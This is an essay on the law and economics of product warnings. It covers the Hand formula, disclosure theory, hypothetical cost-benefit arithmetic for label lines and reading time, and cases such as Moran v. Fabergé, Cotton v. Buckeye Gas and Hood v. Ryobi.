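# Are cheap warnings owed? Cost, benefit and mandatory risk disclosure, from product labels to frontier AI

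## The argument from low cost and how to put numbers on it

A duty to warn is the legal obligation of a seller, or another party with better knowledge, to tell people about a danger. In the United States, courts enforce it through failure-to-warn claims, lawsuits in which the plaintiff blames an injury on a missing or inadequate warning. Legislatures and agencies add mandated disclosure, a legal requirement to give information to users, the public or a government office. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) dates the federal mandates from the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. A 1927 statute made sellers put the word "poison" on a dozen highly toxic chemicals, and cigarette packs have carried warnings since 1966 (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019, *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*). In 2025, California's SB 53 extended mandated disclosure to the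 companies that train the largest AI models.

Much of the appeal of mandatory warnings is their low cost. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) ask who could oppose low-cost policies that give people health and safety warnings, then point out that little data shows such policies work. According to Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a text for law students, warnings cost so little that leaving one out can look negligent if it would have prevented even a modest number of injuries. Schwartz and Appel (2008), in *Effective Communication of Warnings in the Workplace*, add that a cheap warning makes the user the "least-cost avoider", the person who can prevent the injury at the lowest cost.

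Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. One party, usually the seller, knows of a danger.
2. The people exposed to it do not know, because the danger is latent: an ordinary user would not notice or expect it.
3. Telling them is cheap.
4. The harm, if it comes, is serious.
5. So the party that knows owes them a warning.

Most of this has a counterpart in the law. Under California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, the plaintiff must show that the risk was known or knowable, that it was substantial, and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it. The plaintiff must also show that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm, which is not among the five steps. None of these elements concerns cost.

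### The Hand formula and section 2(c)

The usual way to make "cheap" and "serious" precise comes from a court case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the lines of a row of barges and then cast off another line nearby. The row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it below the waterline, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by, but nobody was aboard the barge to see the leak because its attendant, the "bargee", had gone ashore the afternoon before.

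In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for skipping the precaution if

B < P × L.

This is the Hand formula, though Hand put no figures into it. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

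The court's division of the damages is less famous, but it bears directly on warnings. The absent bargee could have given two warnings, and the court reduced the owner's recovery only for the one that somebody would have acted on. Had the bargee been aboard, he might have protested about the lines, but Hand saw no ground for thinking that the tug's men would have paid any attention, so the owner recovered in full for the collision. The bargee would also have found the leak and called for help, which would have brought the pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

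The modern rule for products is section 2(c) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a 1998 summary of product liability law that state courts may adopt. The Restatement divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Under section 2(c), a product has a warning defect if "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and if their omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". In *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, Geistfeld (1997) works from a draft of the rule and judges adequacy by the risk-utility test, which is close to Hand's comparison because it weighs the cost of a change against the injuries it would prevent.

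The wording leaves much undecided. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, writes that the standard has troubled courts and commentators, and backs a proposal by the Restatement's drafters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, to require a "reasonable alternative warning". In Utah, where the Supreme Court has adopted section 2, who must be warned depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances. The factors that the American Law Institute lists from that decision include the gravity of the risk and the likelihood that a middleman will pass the warning on.

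### Why a seller might say nothing

Without a law, a seller may withhold a warning that costs a fraction of a cent to print, because the bigger worry is usually that the warning will reduce what buyers are willing to pay. Geistfeld gives the example of a flat-dweller who wants to use an outdoor gas grill indoors. She expects the smoke but doesn't know that leaking gas can explode in a closed room, and if the seller tells her, she will not buy the grill. Or take a product with an unavoidable one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1,000 injury. The expected cost to each buyer is $10, so buyers who don't know about the risk overvalue the product by $10, and the seller profits from the mistake. Liability can reverse the incentive. In another of Geistfeld's examples, disclosure would lower what the average buyer thinks the product is worth by $10, but the lawsuits that follow silence would add $11 to its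 price, so the seller does better to disclose the risk.

Economists have a well-known reply to the argument from low cost. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, addressed almost the same argument. People sometimes claim that the law should step in because sellers mislead buyers by withholding facts they could disclose for next to nothing. Grossman thought that rational buyers would not be misled. Suppose a closed box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows the number, and lying is impossible. If the label says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Any seller with a product better than the worst therefore gains by disclosing its quality.

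Paul Milgrom published the same result in the same year. Economists call the process unravelling, and it requires no statute. The maker of the safest product announces its safety, which lowers buyers' opinion of every product whose maker is still silent. The maker of the next safest product then has the same reason to speak, and so on, until only the maker of the most dangerous product is silent and buyers can infer the danger from that silence.

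Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, and real markets in dangerous goods break several of them. For example, buyers have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were too trusting about what they had not been told, as the players who withheld information had correctly expected, at least without repeated feedback. Cinema audiences make a similar mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues review research finding that films studios keep from critics initially do better than films critics have seen and panned. They also report that before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, makers of fattier salad dressings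 left them off, and that sales of those dressings fell once labels were required.

Sellers also have to know how dangerous their own product is. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, restate a 1985 result by Ronald Dye that if some sellers have no information, those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for ignorant. Buyers, in turn, need some way to check what they read. A buyer can count apples, but she cannot tell whether a label that lists one small hazard has left out a large one. Geistfeld notes that it might take a lawsuit to find out.

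Voluntary disclosure failed for cigarettes for another reason. A company with a somewhat less harmful brand could in principle have advertised that, but the advertising would have reminded smokers what cigarettes do and reduced demand for every brand, including its own. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm.

Low cost alone does not justify a mandate. When disclosure is free and the other assumptions hold, sellers disclose without a law. When cost is the only thing stopping them from disclosing, a mandate produces more disclosure than is worthwhile, a result that Dranove and Jin take from Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 work. The case for a mandate has to rest on some other problem, such as inattentive buyers or claims that nobody can check, and those same problems can weaken the warning that the law requires.

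### What share of people heed the warning

Hand's precaution was a man on a barge, who would have done some good simply by being there and doing his job. A label does nothing until somebody acts on it. Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, states the point without softening it: leaving aside effects such as anxiety or relief, a warning that changes no behaviour has no value to the person it was meant for. The sum therefore needs another term. Let h be the share of people at risk who notice the warning, understand it and heed it, meaning that they act as it asks. If heeding removes the danger completely, the test becomes

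B < h × P × L.

Because h is a product of several shares, it can be small even when none of them is very small. If half of the people at risk notice a label, half of those understand it, and two in five of those follow it, h is one in ten.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a million bottles of a household liquid, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury that costs $1 million. The company should therefore expect about one injury, or $1 million of harm. A warning adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each label, or $1,000 in all. If one in ten people at risk heeds it, the expected benefit is $100,000, a hundred times the cost.

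| Share of people at risk who heed | Expected harm prevented | Cost of printing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

The label fails the test only if fewer than one person in a thousand heeds it. The same threshold can be expressed as a break-even reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of harm at which a disclosure pays for itself. For this label, it is the printing cost per bottle divided by the cost of the injury, or one in a billion. The label therefore pays for itself if it lowers the risk from 1,000 in a billion to 999 in a billion.

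In this example, the argument from low cost still holds easily with the extra term included, so the fact that most people ignore labels is not enough reason to object to this one. But the margin depends on the danger. If the injury were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion per bottle, the expected harm from the whole batch would drop to $1,000, and everyone at risk would have to heed the warning just to cover the printing cost.

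Printing is also only part of B, which includes the burden of heeding the warning. Geistfeld cites a study of a caustic drain opener whose users valued avoiding the nuisance of rubber gloves at 17 cents a bottle, 170 times the printing cost in the invented example. If heeding the invented label meant wearing the same gloves, each person who heeded it would gain 83 cents rather than a dollar. The benefit would be $83,000, and the threshold would rise only slightly, to about one in 830. B also includes the time and attention a warning takes from everyone who reads it (reading cost) and the attention each warning loses when more are added (dilution). Both are central to *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas* (1988).

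The heeding rate, h, is harder to estimate. Measured rates vary a great deal from one label to another, and a general rate may be the wrong one to use, because h should cover only people who would otherwise have been hurt. Someone who reads every label may be the sort of person who would have worn gloves regardless, in which case the label didn't prevent an injury.

### Three ways a disclosure can work

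In the bottle example, the user keeps the product and takes care with it, but a warning may instead lead people to avoid the product. According to the model instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40C*, a warning may be to use a product in a particular way or with particular care, or not to use it at all under certain circumstances.

When people decline the product, the sum needs another entry, because some of them will be making a mistake. Robinson and colleagues sort people by whether the product is worth its risk to them and by whether the warning makes them stop. In slightly simplified form, the payoff from the warning is

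T = (G × m₁) − (V × m₂) − (W × m₃).

Here m₁ is the number of people who give up the product and are better off without it, and G is what each of them gains. The m₂ people also give it up, but it was good for them, and each loses V. One of the paper's examples is a person who stops eating fish altogether because some species contain mercury. The m₃ people keep using the product, and W is the worry or disgust that the warning causes each of them. These losses can easily exceed the cost of printing the warning. If one buyer in a hundred puts the hypothetical bottle back on the shelf, and it would have been worth $2 to each of them after allowing for price and risk, those 10,000 people lose $20,000 in total.

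Disclosure can also change what the disclosing company does. In 2003 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration ordered food makers to list trans fat, an ingredient linked to heart disease, on nutrition labels from 2006. Few shoppers know how many grams are too many, but manufacturers could generally reformulate their products, and Robinson and colleagues explain why competition would push them to. Suppose that removing the risk would raise a product's sales by 15 per cent if its maker had no rivals. If rivals' labels still showed the ingredient, the gain might be 40 per cent, because shoppers could switch brands. Loewenstein and colleagues find that when disclosure does good, it is often because producers change what they do. They quote the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who says that the federal rule requiring companies to tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to affect employers' decisions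 more than employees'.

When disclosure works by changing what the company does, h in the bottle calculation is the wrong thing to measure, because few readers need to act as long as the company expects that someone, such as a customer or a union, might. Disclosure can also change the company's behavior for the worse. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose every finding leads a firm to investigate less, as when a drug company that must publish its studies of side effects runs fewer of them.

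### Preventing harm and respecting choice

The discussion so far has assumed that warnings are meant to prevent harm. People also defend them as a way of respecting users, who bear the risk and so should decide whether to take it. Loewenstein and colleagues count this among the main attractions of disclosure. Calorie counts on a menu help diners who want to lose weight and leave everyone else free to ignore them. Viscusi is less enthusiastic, and insists that warnings have a real economic purpose beyond satisfying a "right to know".

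The two grounds differ on how to count someone who reads a warning, understands it and takes the risk anyway. She adds no benefit to the bottle sum. But if the point was to let her choose, the warning succeeded, and a low rate of heeding is no argument against it. Courts in the polio vaccine suits required warnings for this reason. The first two parts of h still matter on this ground, because a warning in type too small to notice, or in terms that few users understand, doesn't give users a choice, however little it cost to print.

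## Moran v. Fabergé (1975), a missing line on a cologne bottle

The Court of Appeals of Maryland made the argument from low cost almost explicitly in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), a case about a bottle of cologne. On the evening of 8 June 1969, Nancy Moran, who was 17, was visiting friends at a house in Hillcrest Heights, Maryland. She was alone in the basement with Randy Williams, a 15-year-old girl who lived there, when they wondered whether a lit candle shaped like a Christmas tree was scented. They decided it wasn't. Randy said "Well, let's make it scented" and poured some of Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto the candle, below the flame. A burst of fire burned Nancy's neck and breasts and left permanent scars.

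The bottle carried no warning about fire, and the cologne was about 82 per cent alcohol. An expert put its flash point, the lowest temperature at which a flame will ignite the vapour, at 73°F (23°C), roughly the temperature of the basement that night. Fabergé already printed a flammability warning on the aerosol version of the same cologne, and said the difference was due to the propellant. Testimony from its chief perfumer and one of its chemists indicated that the company knew the liquid could burn and had foreseen that it might be dangerous near a flame.

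The jury found Fabergé negligent and cleared both girls. It awarded Nancy $27,000 and her father $2,701.34 for medical expenses. The trial judge then threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, and an intermediate appeal court agreed. In *Moran v. Williams*, Powers (1974) wrote for that court that Tigress had been on sale since 1942 without a complaint about a fire like this one. Powers concluded that Fabergé had no duty to warn against scenting a burning candle with the cologne, because nothing in the evidence suggested the company should have expected anyone to do so. Anyone could list dangerous uses of gasoline, but nobody expects a warning with each sale. In February 1975, Maryland's highest court reversed that decision by six votes to one and restored the verdict.

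### What Fabergé had to foresee

Judge Digges, writing for the majority, thought Powers had required the wrong kind of foresight. The harm only had to fall within a "general field of danger" that the manufacturer should have anticipated, even if it could not have predicted the exact accident. People keep both cologne and open flames at home. A woman at her dressing table might light a cigarette too close to the open bottle, or knock it with her elbow and splash a burning candle. If Fabergé should have expected accidents like those, it could not escape liability because the actual accident was stranger. The jury could weigh the 27 years without a reported fire, but that record did not settle the case. The court held only that a jury could find negligence on this evidence, whatever the judges might have done in the jury's place.

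Digges wrote much less about cost. He started from the ordinary balance of negligence law, which the Hand formula expresses, and observed that a warning usually costs next to nothing, "amounting only to the expense of adding some more printing to a label". The balance would therefore "almost always weigh in favor" of warning people about latent dangers, if the manufacturer otherwise had a duty to warn. This remark lasted longest in later cases, although neither side in Moran had disputed the point and so nobody had reason to test it.

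Judge O'Donnell, the lone dissenter, accepted most of the law as the majority stated it but objected to how the majority applied it to the facts. In one of the cases the majority relied on, a child had died after drinking furniture polish, and the manufacturer knew of 32 earlier cases, ten of them fatal. Fabergé had no such history, and the test had shown only that the vapour caught fire when a flame was a quarter of an inch from the liquid. O'Donnell was prepared to assume that the company owed a warning to a woman who knocked the bottle onto a candle while putting cologne on, but not to someone who used a skin freshener to perfume a candle. Borrowing an example from Fabergé's lawyer, he argued that a distiller would not be liable if somebody poured 150-proof rum on a lighted candle to make the candle smell of rum.

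The rum example is weaker than it looks, because most adults probably know that strong spirits burn, and neither girl knew that cologne does. O'Donnell also concedes that Fabergé might owe a warning to the woman at the dressing table, and that warning would be the same line of print on the same bottle that Randy took off the shelf. O'Donnell's distinction affects who can recover damages, but not whether the bottle should carry the warning.

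### From "almost always" to "always"

Lawyers noticed the decision quickly. Greenwald (1975), in *Evolving Consumer Safeguards*, presented it as a change in the duty to warn. Over the next 25 years, the decision's passage about printing costs became almost a formula.

The same reasoning appeared in New York in *Cooley v. Carter-Wallace Inc* (1984), although the manufacturer there had printed a warning. Stanley Cooley's doctor suggested a hair-removing cream such as Nair before a vasectomy. The label said not to use Nair on the genital area. Cooley read this and worried, but used Nair there anyway, and after the operation he developed an infection that kept him in hospital for over a month. Green, for the majority, wrote that because warnings often cost so little, the balance "usually weighs in favor of an obligation to warn". The court refused to dismiss the suit, since a reader of that label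 might have expected a rash and not a permanent injury. Moule, dissenting, answered that Cooley had ignored a clear instruction and that manufacturers could not be expected to list every injury that misuse might cause.

Alaska's highest court went further in *Ross Laboratories v. Thies* (Matthews, 1986). The product was Polycose, a glucose solution that can badly dehydrate a baby if given undiluted. Ross sold it in a bottle ready to take a nipple, and a store shelved it with the baby products. The store argued that a jury should weigh a warning's benefits against its costs. Matthews cited *Moran* and replied that the law required no such analysis. If a danger is substantial and an ordinary user would not recognise it, the balance "must always be struck in favor" of warning.

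It is hard to disagree on those facts. The employees who chose the shelf, the aunt who bought the bottle and the mother who fed it to the baby all testified that they had read the label, so nearly everyone would probably have heeded a warning. Ross could have copied the wording from a drug reference book for doctors, which already carried a notice against giving undiluted Polycose to infants without a physician's supervision. The court refused to compare costs and benefits. That comparison would have favoured the warning by a wide margin here, but a rule that skips it also applies to products whose labels nobody reads.

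One such product was a backyard trampoline. In *Anderson v. Hedstrom Corp*, Smith (1999) quoted Green's passage when ruling on the claim of Joseph Anderson, who was left quadriplegic at 24 after bouncing off the edge. Two identical labels on the jumping surface, each less than two inches high, warned against somersaults, landing on the head or neck, jumping two at a time, wet surfaces and worn parts, and gave age and weight limits. Anderson noticed none of these warnings. His father had read the manual but remembered only the word "Caution" and the rule about somersaults. Anderson claimed that the warnings omitted or left unclear at least five other points, including the need to stay in the centre, which appeared on a page in the middle of the manual. Smith refused to dismiss the claim, partly because a jury might think that Anderson would have read a more prominent label.

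Manufacturers' lawyers have complained about this line of decisions. In *Warning! Failure to Read this Article May Be Hazardous*, Bowbeer, Lumish and Cohen (2000) cite both *Thies* and *Anderson* as evidence that courts almost universally see warnings as cheap, and object that judges and juries count only the "paper and ink". One of the three was in-house counsel at 3M, and they were writing for companies that get sued, but their complaint describes *Moran* fairly.

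### How many lines the bottle would need

Suppose that printing is the only cost, and that it comes to a tenth of a cent per label, as with the hypothetical household liquid. The two awards in *Moran* total about $29,700, which would pay for the extra line on nearly 30 million bottles. If this was the only such fire in Tigress's 27 years and one person in ten would have heeded the warning, the line pays for itself as long as Fabergé sold fewer than about three million bottles in that time. If one in a hundred would have heeded it, the limit drops to about 300,000. Neither opinion reports the sales, and a jury award is a rough measure of harm, so the calculation can't be completed, but it does show that a single freak accident can be enough to justify a line of print.

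But the same arithmetic works for any other accident that is about as likely. With no complaints on record, a fire from scenting a candle looked no more probable in 1969 than many other accidents with a glass bottle of perfumed alcohol, such as a toddler drinking the cologne or someone splashing it in an eye.

Under the majority's approach to foreseeability, a manufacturer needs a line for each hazard, not for each accident, which limits the length of the list. "Flammable, keep away from flame" covers the candle, the cigarette and the elbow. But courts have been erratic about which hazards count. Digges noted that one court had let a jury decide whether a company should have foreseen paint splashing into a helper's eye, while another had ruled that a company could not have foreseen a housewife splashing cleaning fluid into hers. A cautious manufacturer that reads both decisions will print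 a warning about eyes. If each line costs a tenth of a cent and is tested separately, twenty lines pass as easily as one. Printing costs will therefore never limit the number of warnings, but the reader's attention might, and that was the subject of *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas*.

### Whether Randy would have read it

A friend had given the cologne to Mrs Grigsby, the owner's wife, who kept it above the washing machine to scent the laundry. Randy could have heeded a warning only if he had noticed it between having the idea and pouring, read it earlier, or heard about it from Mrs Grigsby. Nancy, who was hurt, had almost no chance to read a warning. She thought the liquid was coming out of a spray and was not sure it was cologne.

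There was still a case for the label, because the information would have been new to both girls and easy to understand and act on. But Nancy testified that she guessed she already knew not to pour an unknown liquid on a flame, so general knowledge of the danger had given little protection. The jury found that Fabergé's negligence caused the injury, but the majority never discussed in its opinion whether either girl would have looked at the label.

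A later lawsuit gives some idea of what the missing line might have achieved. In *Nowak Ex Rel. Nowak v. Faberge U.S.A., Inc* (Nealon, 1992), a minor, Alison Nowak, had a can of Aqua Net hair spray that would not spray. She tried a can opener, then punctured the side to pour the contents into a pump bottle, and a gas stove ignited the spray. The can had warnings on the back that the contents were flammable and that users should not puncture it, along with others about eyes, heat, children and deliberate inhalation. Alison had read the brand name and the offer of 33 per cent more on the front, but not the "little, tiny words" on the back. A psychologist testifying for her said that teenagers used a disproportionate share of the product and were not inclined to follow instructions.

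The jury found both the valve and the warnings defective and awarded $1.5 million, which Nealon upheld. Alison said that she would have noticed a warning on the top of the can, though one injured girl's testimony can't establish how many people read hair spray cans. Her experts wanted the warning there, in large, bright type. The expense would go beyond ink, because companies use the most visible parts of a can to sell the product. When Fabergé replaced a non-flammable propellant with butane and propane, its marketing department made the final decision on the warning, and the company decided that "everything must be made to appear the same".

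### Dangers that need no warning

Even under *Moran*, a manufacturer need not warn of every danger. The Court of Appeals of Maryland saw no need to tell people that a knife cuts or that a stove burns fingers. New York's rule, as Smith quotes it, is that no duty exists when a warning "would have added nothing to the user's appreciation of the danger", though juries usually decide whether that is so. This fits a cost-benefit test, since a warning prevents no injuries if everyone at risk already knows the danger.

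Whether a danger is obvious depends on who is buying the product. In 1959 the Maryland court ruled against a homeowner whose skin was burned by wet concrete, because the builders who normally bought it knew it was caustic. In a footnote to *Moran*, the same court wondered whether it would still decide that case the same way, now that suppliers were selling ready-mixed concrete to amateurs.

Companies also have no duty to warn about dangers they could not have known about, but they cannot escape the duty by declining to look. According to Bowbeer and colleagues, courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and expect them to carry out reasonable tests. This partly addresses Dranove and Jin's worry that a duty to disclose findings leads firms to investigate less. Fabergé could not have argued that the danger was unknowable, since its own staff knew that the cologne would burn.

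Some courts excuse remote dangers too. Bowbeer and colleagues quote an Iowa decision that requires no warning when the probability of injury is "remote, slight, or inconsequential". Fabergé might well have won under that standard, given its 27 years without a fire. In 2013 Maryland's highest court made a version of the heeding question part of the duty itself. Wilner's opinion in *Georgia Pacific, LLC v. Farrar* held that a manufacturer had no duty to warn the family of a worker who brought asbestos dust home on his clothes, partly because no warning given at the time could have had any practical effect.

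If a product has twenty real dangers that its maker knows about and that are hidden from its users, none of these exceptions lets the maker leave any of them off the label.

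## Cotton v. Buckeye Gas (1988), what each added warning costs the reader

Eugene Cotton spent the night of 27 January 1985 looking after propane heaters in an unfinished building at Tysons Corner, Virginia. The heaters kept new concrete warm enough to cure, and plastic sheeting held in the heat. Cotton changed the gas cylinders as they ran low, but he left the valves open on the ones he removed and stored them on the same floor. Leaking gas caught fire and burned him severely. Investigators found 35 used cylinders that still held gas, with their valves wide open.

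Buckeye Gas, the supplier, had labelled the cylinders "flammable" in large, bold letters and told users to keep them out of living areas. Cotton argued that Buckeye owed him four more warnings: that propane can explode, that users should shut the valves on used cylinders, that they should not keep cylinders in enclosed, unventilated places, and that gas may escape from a cylinder that seems empty. A jury found for him, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and a federal appeals court upheld the judge.

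In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products Company*, Judge Williams (1988) rejected the idea, central to *Moran*, that an extra warning costs little more than ink. He conceded that in hindsight a warning about the accident that happened looks almost free. But he argued that the main burden is the time and effort readers need to take in the message, and that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item".

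Cotton could pick his four warnings because he knew which accident had happened, whereas Buckeye had to write its label beforehand. Williams therefore compared the existing label with one that carried every warning as valuable as Cotton's four, not just those four. Buckeye had avoided a long label by putting a short message on the cylinder and giving customers a trade association pamphlet with the details. The pamphlet, a copy of which hung on the bulletin board at Cotton's site, told users to close the valves, use cylinders only in ventilated areas and store spare ones outside.

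Williams called these costs "obvious" but offered no evidence of how much an extra line weakens the others. The costs are less obvious for some of the four items than for others. "Close valve after use" is only four words long, and the county fire marshal's office concluded that closed valves would have prevented the fire. On a building site, that line is arguably more useful than the advice about living areas, which was already on the label.

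The better objection to the valve warning is that Cotton's employer, the concrete company Miller & Long, had already trained him to close the valves. He testified that he knew escaping gas could catch fire and burn him, but had thought open cylinders were safe in a closed space as long as there was no flame. He said the word "explosive" and a line about ventilation would have led him to shut the valves or knock holes in the plastic. Williams found it "utterly implausible" that someone who had disregarded a direct instruction about valves would pierce plastic sheets because of a label.

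### Hood's saw and its seven warnings

Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi miter saw in Maryland in February 1995. The next day, the blade guards kept the blade from passing all the way through a piece of wood about four inches high. He unscrewed the guards, finished the cut and kept sawing without them for about twenty minutes. Then the blade flew off, cut off part of his left thumb and gashed his right leg.

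Ryobi had told Hood at least seven times not to use the saw without its blade guards, in three labels on the saw and four passages in the manual. Hood had read the manual and most of the labels, but he complained that none of the warnings gave the reason. He had assumed that the guards kept fingers and clothing away from the blade, and did not know that they also stopped the blade from coming off.

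Wilkinson (1999), in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, applied Maryland law and, citing *Moran*, weighed benefits against costs. The opinion counted more than printing among the costs, because manufacturers who add line after line end up with labels "too prolix to read and too technical to understand". Ryobi said it had sold thousands of saws like Hood's, and Hood could point to only one similar accident, from about fifteen years earlier. The court held that the warnings were adequate as a matter of law, so no jury would hear the claim.

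The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, however, let failure-to-warn claims proceed in another case about a miter saw used without its guard, although the defendants argued that the danger was obvious.

Hood had a better argument than Cotton. He had read the warnings, so he would probably have read the missing fact too, and it was new to him. The court did not try to estimate the figures needed to tell whether six more words, such as "or the blade may fly off", would have burdened other readers more than they were worth.

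### The price of five seconds

The example of the million bottles, where the injury costs $1 million and one person in ten heeds the warning, leaves out reading time. Suppose every buyer spends five seconds on the label and an hour of a buyer's time is worth $20. Reading then costs about 2.8 cents per buyer, or $28,000 in all, compared with $1,000 for printing.

| Chance of injury per bottle | Harm prevented | Printing | Reading |
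|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | $28,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $28,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | $1,000 | $1,000 | $28,000 |

At the original risk, the label still passes the cost-benefit test, but its benefit is now about three and a half times its cost instead of a hundred times. Its cost exceeds its benefit once the risk falls below about one in 3.5 million. At one in a hundred million, the benefit would just cover printing, but the time readers spend on the label would be worth 28 times as much. Even if everyone heeded it, the label would prevent only $10,000 of harm, or one cent per buyer, while taking nearly three cents' worth of each buyer's time.

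The reading cost comes only from buyers who read the label. If only half of the buyers do, it drops to $14,000, but fewer people can then heed the warning. If nobody reads the label, the only cost is the ink, but the label does no good.

An added warning may do more harm by making people less likely to heed the other warnings than by taking up their time. Suppose the original label gains a second line about the one-in-a-hundred-million hazard, which would prevent $1,000 of harm. If the extra line lowers the share of people who heed the first warning from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, the first warning prevents $1,000 less harm. The label then prevents no more harm than it did before, and people spend extra time reading it.

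The same arithmetic gives Hood a stronger case. Suppose Ryobi sold 10,000 of the saws, his was the only such injury, and it cost him $50,000. The expected harm is then $5 per saw. Six words take perhaps two seconds to read, which at the same wage costs about 1.1 cents. The benefit of adding them would match that cost if they prevented one in every 450 such injuries. These figures are invented and leave out dilution, but they suggest that "thousands" of sales and one or two accidents are weaker evidence against a warning than Wilkinson thought.

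### What shoppers remembered

Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information*, tried to measure the effect of label clutter. In 1985 their interviewers stopped 957 shoppers at a mall or hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, all of whom had recently used toilet bowl cleaner or garden insecticide. Each shopper had two minutes to examine a realistic bottle of one product, with an invented brand name and one of five labels. The interviewer then hid the bottle and asked what directions the shopper would give a friend who had never used such a product.

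The cleaner's label came with or without information about risks and precautions. The insecticide had three labels. The first gave only directions for use, the second gave risks and precautions with shorter directions, and the third gave risks and precautions with the full directions. The third was modeled on the label of a real insecticide, Ortho Malathion.

For both products, people recalled over 50 per cent more risks and precautions when the label included risk information. They also recalled fewer directions for use, though the fall was statistically significant only for the insecticide. Among people who saw the full insecticide directions, 55.1 per cent of the first two things they mentioned concerned use when the label gave no risk information, and 28.4 per cent when it did.

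When the researchers added clutter, in the form of extra detail about how to apply the insecticide, people recalled fewer directions for use, which fell from 37.7 to 28.4 per cent of the first two answers. The total number of risks and precautions hardly changed, but people mentioned more general harms, such as the product being poisonous, and fewer specific steps, such as wearing gloves.

That last result gives Williams some support, because "shut the valve" is a specific step, but the evidence is weak. Magat and colleagues call the shift significant, but its test statistics were just under 1.9, and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96. The clutter consisted of directions, so the experiment did not test what happens when a label with five warnings gets a sixth. About 180 people saw each of the two labels. That is too few to detect a change of about one percentage point in the share of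 people who remember a line, and in the bottle example a tenth of a point was enough to cancel the benefit. The researchers add that real buyers can take longer than two minutes and can reread the label at home.

After shoppers mentioned a way the product could hurt them, their next answer was a precaution about half the time. The researchers concluded that harms play a central role in memory by bringing related precautions to mind. This helps Hood, because it is a reason to tell people what will happen if they remove the guard.

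### Whether a jury can weigh attention

Henderson and Twerski argued in 1990, before they drafted the *Restatement*, that courts could not judge these claims rationally. In *Fixing Failure to Warn* (2015), they recall having called the law an "empty shell" because a plaintiff could reach a jury just by asserting that a warning was inadequate. In the 1990 article, as Geistfeld summarises it, they said that juries tend to find that a warning gave too little emphasis to whichever risk hurt the plaintiff, and that sellers respond by over-warning. They considered judging adequacy "intractable".

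A footnote from that article, which the defence lawyer Bexis quotes on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, explains why trials hide the harm from cluttered labels. Over-warning leads people to discount warnings they should heed, but the resulting accidents "are not before the court". The jury sees the burned worker who wanted another warning, but not the people who were hurt because they missed a warning on a crowded label and who may not know they missed it.

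Geistfeld thinks that juries can cope if judges ask them the right questions. Many bad verdicts, on this view, come from courts that ignored the reader's costs, so they prove little about juries that have proper instructions. For a missing instruction, Geistfeld would have the jury work through five questions:

1. Would the average consumer find the precaution worth taking? If not, the seller wins.
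2. Is the need for it already common knowledge? If so, the seller wins.
3. Would the average consumer think it more important than something already on the label? If so, the injured person wins.
4. Would adding it seriously weaken the other warnings? If so, the seller wins.
5. Would the average consumer find it worthwhile to read the whole label to reach it? If so, the injured person wins, and otherwise the seller does.

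The third question is clever because a seller who fills a label with trivia makes it easier for the next plaintiff to show that the label omits something more important. It would also have helped Cotton, since closing the valve probably matters more to a building worker than keeping cylinders out of living areas. But the second question would have been difficult for him if most people who handle propane cylinders know to close the valves.

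In *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, Rheingold and Feinglass (1997) reject this approach entirely. Rheingold represented injured people and advised the drafters of the *Restatement*. They observe that courts have generally refused to count reading time as a cost, and they agree. They consider overload mostly theoretical and think a sensible layout, with large type or colour for the serious risks, takes care of it. They also trust juries, which already decide whether a driver or the owner of a pavement behaved reasonably, without needing scientific proof of what is reasonable.

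They rely on a study by David Grether, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who argued that people given a lot of information pick out the few facts they need. Magat and colleagues had already answered that people in such studies had the information in front of them throughout. Somebody spraying roses, by contrast, has to remember the label or reread it.

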